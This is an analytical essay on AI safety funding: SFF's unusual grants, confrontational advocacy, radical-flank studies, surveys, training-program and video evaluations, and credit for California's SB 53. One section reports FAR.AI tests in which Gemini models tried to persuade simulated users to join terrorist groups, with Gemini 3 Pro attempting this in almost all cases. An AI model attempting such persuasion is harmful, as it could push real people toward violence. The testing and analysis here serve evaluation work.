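Some of SFF's grants are unconventional but not confrontational. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* lists fertility, longevity and memetics (the study of how ideas spread) among the causes outside AI and biosecurity. The table shows four such grants, with the amount Speculators approved early and the amount SFF recommended at the end of the round.

| Grantee | Field | Speculation Grant | Final recommendation | Main source |
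| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovelle Bio | Fertility | $305,000 | $667,000 | Main Track |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | Longevity | $340,000 | $220,000 | Freedom Track |
| Open Memetics Institute | Memetics | $100,000 | $100,000 | Freedom Track |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Mathematics and metaphysics | $235,000 | $85,000 | Main Track |

The four final recommendations total $1.07m, about 3% of the round. The Main and Freedom tracks each supplied most of the money for two of them, so both panels were willing to fund unusual projects.

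Speculators gave Vitalism $120,000 more than SFF eventually recommended, and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $150,000 more. SFF doesn't ask for the excess back, and these two amounts make up nearly half of the $590,000 by which Speculation Grants exceeded the round's recommendations. By 2026 there were about 40 Speculators, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, so one of them could pay for a small, strange project almost alone.

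Supporters of this arrangement say an SFF grant shouldn't count as the field's endorsement, because it may reflect one evaluator's enthusiasm. By contrast, they say, people tend to read a staffed fund's grants as approval of everything the grantee does, which gives the fund a reason to avoid a project even when it thinks the money would be well spent. But SFC says it takes responsibility for what it facilitates, which moves SFF somewhat closer to a staffed fund.

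The disowned grant to Ovelle Bio shows that even a peaceful project can divide evaluators. Still, the risks of such projects are mostly that the work fails or that critics use it to make the funder look eccentric. Longevity and memetics research is unlikely to make an official stop talking to other grantees. SFF seems much more comfortable with strange science than with heated politics. In 2026 it also offered $2m–4m for research on human self-enhancement while tightening its rules on advocacy.

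### Neglect and backlash

The main argument for funding confrontational groups is that so few funders do. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots advocacy, which tries to organize ordinary members of the public, may be the most underfunded part of the field relative to its urgency and potential. Gates thinks that there is probably little time left to slow AI down, that many people don't realize nobody is covering this work, and that money would be useful within weeks.

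Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and the organizations in the post mostly wrote their own descriptions, so funders should check the claims. Gates says that money is short both for 501(c)(3) charities and for 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby much more freely. Tax law could explain why foundations avoid 501(c)(4) groups, but they could easily fund the charities they also neglect, so some of them must doubt the work, fear being associated with it, or lack the staff to look at it.

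If ten informed funders looked at a protest group and concluded that it would do harm, the gap in its budget is a warning to the next donor. If they never looked, or looked and worried about bad press, the gap provides almost no evidence about the group and is an opportunity for anyone less worried. A donor considering a grant can ask the others why they declined, though those who feared bad publicity may not want to say so.

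Gates adds that a shortage of money can make groups timid, because they save what they have instead of acting. If that's true, a group's poor record is partly a result of too little funding. But a weak group would give the same explanation, so a funder might test it with a grant large enough to end the shortage, say a full year of salaries, and see whether the group does more.

Opponents worry about how these grants affect the rest of the field. Suppose moderate groups have a 20% chance of getting a useful law passed, and a confrontational campaign would add one percentage point through its own efforts. If the campaign annoys enough legislators to lower the moderates' chance to 19%, it achieves nothing overall. If it makes the moderates look more reasonable and raises their chance to 21%, the benefit doubles. The figures are illustrative, but the effect on other groups can easily be as large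 as the direct effect, so two funders can agree about how well a protest group is run and still disagree about the grant.

SFC and Gates also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear. In the paper on its advisory panel, the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that if AI causes more chaos in the coming years, SFC expects more AI grants to carry pronounced risks and expects to decline more of them. Gates wants more grassroots funding, and sooner, because time is running out. A careless campaign could be more dangerous in a tense period, as SFC thinks, but that is also when the public pays most attention. A funder that becomes more cautious as the danger grows may therefore refuse to fund advocacy when it could achieve the most.

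### Experiments on radical flanks

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and several have tested whether it helps or hurts the moderates. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group was but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

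Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. A radical agenda didn't have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

In an earlier set of six experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests such as blocking highways or vandalizing property reduced support for the movement that carried them out. In five of the six, the protests also reduced support for the movement's cause. These results can be true alongside the later finding, because an extreme group can make itself and its cause less popular while a moderate group benefits from the comparison.

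A real campaign also provides some evidence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. That is an increase of about a twentieth, the same proportion as in the invented example of the law. But the study had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, so something else in the news may have contributed, and greater support for an organization falls far short of getting a law passed.

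For AI safety funders, the distinction between tactics and agenda matters most. MIRI has a radical agenda but ordinary tactics, a combination that didn't help moderates in the 2022 experiments. Property destruction and violence did help them, but hardly any funder in this field would pay for those tactics, and SFC won't work with people who advocate violence. PauseAI US's peaceful protests fall somewhere between those tactics and MIRI's. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that funders can help think tanks by paying for the kinds of confrontation they find acceptable.

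The comparison with other movements is also imperfect. Most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth before the M25 protests, whereas few voters could name a moderate AI safety group. With no familiar moderate group to compare the protesters with, voters might let a protest affect their view of the whole subject. SFF's panel members also worry mostly about the reactions of officials and company staff, who know the groups personally and may respond quite differently from survey participants.

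A funder could test some of this with a poll. The AI Policy Institute, which already polls Americans about AI, could show a random half of its respondents a news story about a protest outside a lab, then ask all of them about a moderate bill. A few thousand respondents would be enough to detect a shift of about five percentage points, and the poll would probably cost much less than a year's funding for the protest group.

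## What surveys and evaluations say about which approach works

Funders rarely publish evaluations of what their AI safety grants achieved. There are a few surveys on where more money should go, and a few follow-ups of training programs, videos and tests of AI models. Most can show what happened after a grant, but not what would have happened without it.

### Where leaders in the field want more money

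The most relevant recent survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people leading work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026, before the event, the organizers asked attendees where the field should put more resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who consented, but did not report a response rate.

One question let people pick up to three of 14 kinds of work as the "most important to direct significantly more resources to". They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Technical safety research came tenth, picked by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%).

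This result fits SFF's 2025 grants, which leaned towards policy, much better than Schmidt Sciences' academic program. But the question was about additional resources, so some people may have picked advocacy only because they think Coefficient Giving already pays for enough research. The survey also didn't separate protest from quiet lobbying, so it gives little guidance on whether to fund confrontational groups.

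Respondents also rated whether each type of risk should get more or less spending "on the current margin", from −2 to +2. People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on it. This risk is close to the concern behind SFF's Freedom Track. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AI capable of automating over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The question was ambiguous, so some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget and others may have wanted everything to grow.

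Critics objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared many views, and that widely read memos for the event promoted work on human takeover. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading most of the memos. The choice of attendees seems the bigger problem. Many of them presumably run groups that these funders support, or advise the funders, so their agreement with a funder isn't independent evidence that the funder is right.

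In their memos, attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent limits the field more than a lack of money, which seems to favor field-building. But one respondent thought recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organizations was much more important than training juniors, and said most fellowships work as internship programs for the labs. That view supports Halcyon Futures' approach more than it supports introductory courses.

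### Alumni of training programs

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. Its advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, says about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a similar figure from a 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents said they were doing alignment research. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. The share among all those alumni could therefore range from 36%, if no nonrespondents did alignment research, to 90%, if all of them did.

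A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper limit on the program's impact. Some figures in the outcomes table also look wrong. Of the 106 people it covers, about 101 work at an AI safety organization and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least about 81 must be in both groups. That is hard to believe unless the table counts almost any lab job as both. A funder can't tell from these figures whether MATS mainly supplies the labs.

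Alumni most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions). They also cited a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three could help someone get a job without making them better at it. If jobs are scarce, these benefits may partly change who gets hired, so the field would gain less than the alumni do.

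To measure what the program adds, MATS would need to follow similar people who didn't attend, and its waitlist could provide them. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people on the waitlist. The waitlisted applicants ranked lower, but the ranking was noisy. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. People just above and below the cutoff may therefore be quite similar.

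Suppose 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted applicants work in AI safety two years later. MATS could then claim credit for the 20-point difference, or 24 of its 120 fellows, instead of all 96 who work in the field. Each fellow's stipend and computing budget total $27,000, so the cost per person working in the field, excluding housing and staff, would be $34,000 if MATS takes credit for all 96 and $135,000 if it takes credit for 24. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 20 points would be about 14 points either way. Some waitlisted people would also join other fellowships, so the difference would measure what MATS adds to the existing programs, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand it.

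Even with a comparison group, funders could disagree about which careers count as successes. The 2024 survey listed one respondent as working on AI capabilities. *MATS alumni impact analysis* later named three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, and one of them also described the job as alignment work. A funder who sees labs as partners might count that person as a success, while one who wants to stop the labs might count them as a loss.

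An earlier evaluation, the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), estimated the benefits of a prize, a social event and a workshop in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". A shared unit makes programs easier to compare, but evaluators still have to estimate how much of the research would have happened anyway.

### What a minute of video costs

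Videos are easier to measure because YouTube counts the views. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compare channels using this formula:

quality-adjusted minutes = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × message

They then divide by the cost, including unpaid work. The audience weight is the importance of an average viewer compared with a random person. Fidelity is how well a video gets its point across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. The message weight runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the rater likes the message.

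For Miles's own channel, they estimated 31.6 million minutes watched at a cost of $1m, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Multiplying this by the audience weight of 12 and the other two weights, both 1, gives 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The table shows how this result changes with other inputs.

| Minutes watched | Cost | Audience weight | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
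| 31.6m | $1m | 12 | 379 |
| 31.6m | $1m | 4, the weight for another channel, Rational Animations | 126 |
| 31.6m | $1m | 1 | 32 |
| 46.4m, Miles's own figure | $1m | 12 | 557 |
| 143.7m, with videos for the Computerphile channel | $1m | 12 | 1,724 |
| 143.7m | $0.3m | 12 | 5,747 |

Of the three weights, only the audience weight changes Miles's score. Abramovitch based it partly on asking roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social event. People there are much more likely than most viewers to have acted on a video about AI, so their answers don't show how much a typical viewer matters.

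The last three rows use corrections that Miles posted under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. These corrections raise the estimate about fifteenfold, slightly more than the audience weight does. The last row is probably too generous, because the $300,000 leaves out unpaid work and whatever Computerphile spent on its videos. Manifund also has an interest in the results, since some of its most popular projects are AI safety videos. Abramovitch and Chen say it may do more in this area, perhaps by running a fellowship for video makers.

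The ranking also depends on what is counted. Michael Dickens used the original data to rank the channels by views per dollar. Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok videos came first with 217, and Miles's channel was near the bottom with 7. Trazzi would rather count what viewers do. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* describes a video by the channel Siliconversations that led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians from about 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views and a link to the same emailing tool seems to have produced far fewer emails. A funder who wants political pressure has reason to prefer the Siliconversations video, although the number of emails doesn't show whether they changed a politician's vote.

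Surveys of viewers could get closer to what a funder wants to know. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly with traditional media, said its surveys found that an average of 22% of people had changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. Changing minds is part of FLI's theory, but for it to work, those people must also put pressure on someone.

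### The fall in Gemini's compliance

Founders Pledge credits FAR.AI with a more concrete success, a drop of more than 50 percentage points in Gemini's compliance after FAR.AI's disclosure. FAR.AI's measurements don't by themselves establish why compliance fell or what the grant paid for.

FAR.AI used a test introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). The test asks a model to persuade a simulated user, for example to join a terrorist group, and records whether the model tries. It doesn't measure whether a real person would be convinced, so a fall of 50 points means the model tried less often, and the effect on actual violence is unknown.

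Google may well have acted because of the disclosure. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI also told OpenAI and Anthropic about its results, and that newer versions of all three companies' models made far fewer attempts. But the companies were updating their models anyway, and FAR.AI had no similar, uninformed company for comparison.

The improvement at Google also didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models in February. On clearly harmful topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade users in 35% of cases, but Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost all cases. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, including one that urged the model to try as hard as it could, the rate was still 75%. A setting that made the model reason for longer lowered the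 rate to about 25%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero, so a low rate was technically possible.

Across a year of Gemini Pro releases, the rate rose and fell with no overall trend. A comparison of just two releases could therefore show a large drop or rise that has little to do with outside pressure. Founders Pledge doesn't name the versions it compared, though the drop most likely happened in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Founders Pledge's account of its grants in the first half of 2026 doesn't mention the February results.

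Founders Pledge also says Google built its own manipulation tests after the disclosure. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes Google research with more than 10,000 participants, mostly on whether a model could change people's opinions or choices in areas such as finance and health. King says this work doesn't test safeguards on topics such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. The published research therefore can't explain the lower compliance on FAR.AI's topics, and King's post doesn't mention FAR.AI.

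Founders Pledge's grant can't have caused the fall in compliance either, because it pays for later tests, which FAR.AI is developing for the EU's AI Office. The fall is a reason to trust FAR.AI with the money, but the grant's result will depend on whether the AI Office uses the tests and whether companies' later models keep passing them.

Gemini 3 Pro's result supports Founders Pledge's theory better than the original success does. If a company can fix a problem voluntarily and then release a worse model a few months later, funders have a stronger reason to pay for tests that a regulator can require.

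### Who gets credit for a law

Advocacy is harder to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a law would have passed without the campaign for it. For example, SFF supported Encode in 2025, and Encode was one of the official sponsors of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

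A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that Encode had also sponsored. By the time of SB 53, legislators had dropped the most demanding requirements, experts Newsom had consulted had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic had endorsed the new bill. Encode campaigned for both bills, so comparing the two results can't separate its influence from these other changes.

Even someone who knew everything about a campaign might not be able to divide the credit clearly among the groups involved. Suppose three groups campaign for a bill that passes. If the bill needed all three, each group can claim credit for the whole law. If any two would have been enough, the bill would have passed without any particular one of them, so none can claim credit. Real campaigns are usually somewhere in between, and every group has a reason to say that the bill would have failed without it.

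Timing makes this harder. A 2025 grant can't have paid for the 2024 campaign, and any of the money that arrived after the signing can only have paid for later work. The vetoed bill may have helped the later one pass, so a funder who judged Encode at the end of 2024 could have mistaken a useful campaign for a failure.

Several frontier labs had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. To know whether the law reduced risk, a funder would have to find out whether labs now follow their frameworks more closely or report incidents they would otherwise have kept quiet.

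### Evaluating the grantmakers

Most donors can't investigate individual grants, so they might prefer to rely on someone who has evaluated the funders. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. It also relied on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Both funds are now closing.

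Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements this year and found only one that was available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which doesn't focus on AI (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). So in 2026, when the smaller funders may move around $600m, it isn't evaluating any grantmaker that specializes in AI safety. It plans a larger set of evaluations in early 2027.

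The other seven may be good funders that are new, reorganizing or busy. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund once the fund has a track record. Giving What We Can won't apply its 2023 judgment to the new fund, because the managers and scope are different, but it is encouraged that the old managers decided to pass some of their remaining money to the new fund.

By early 2027 the Transformative AI Fund will be only about half a year old, and few of the projects it supports will have had time to succeed or fail, so the evaluation will probably have to look mostly at how the managers choose grants. That can reveal careless decisions or conflicts of interest, but not whether funding many small new projects works better than funding a few established groups.

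Giving What We Can accepts that it may not find a fund to rely on in 2027. If so, its researchers expect to choose grants themselves with expert advice, and donors would again rely mainly on those people's judgment.

### Results that would justify a change

The table lists results that researchers could plausibly get within a few years. The second column has results that should persuade a funder to move money, and the third has results that are more likely but should affect funding much less.

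| Disagreement | Good reason to move money | Weak reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training or direct work | Waitlisted applicants do nearly as much safety work as fellows: less for training | Another survey finds 80% of alumni in the field |
| Technical research or policy | Labs' voluntary fixes keep disappearing in later models, while fixes required by a regulator last: more for policy | One model improves sharply after a disclosure |
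| Frontier labs | Labs repeatedly delay releases because of outside tests: more for shared programs | A lab contributes to a research fund |
| Confrontational grantees | Officials stop meeting moderate groups after a protest campaign, and give it as the reason: less for protest | A bill that the protesters supported passes or fails |

Results like these would affect some funders more than others. If waitlisted applicants did as well as fellows, BlueDot would have a reason to test its own courses the same way, because its whole program depends on adding people to the field. The Transformative AI Fund could move money from training to new organizations without changing its theory. FLI would learn more from an experiment that showed a video to a random half of a group and counted how many in each half wrote to a politician. If the numbers were the same, FLI would have a reason to spend less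 on videos and more on groups that lobby politicians directly.

All of these tests would take too long for some funders. A two-year follow-up of MATS's summer 2026 fellows, for example, would finish in late 2028. A funder who expects transformative AI before then has to decide without the results, even though they might show that its plans are wrong. A funder who expects it in the 2040s can wait, and the study would probably be worth paying for.

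Some disagreements would remain even with perfect studies. Macroscopic can't learn from a follow-up of alumni how much the welfare of AI systems matters compared with human survival. Evidence that an international halt is politically possible wouldn't persuade a funder to support one if they think it would be a mistake. The summit survey is also unlikely to change the minds of funders who distrust the attendees' judgment. They would have more reason to reconsider if people who usually disagree, such as safety staff at the labs and the organizers of protests outside those labs, named the same gap.
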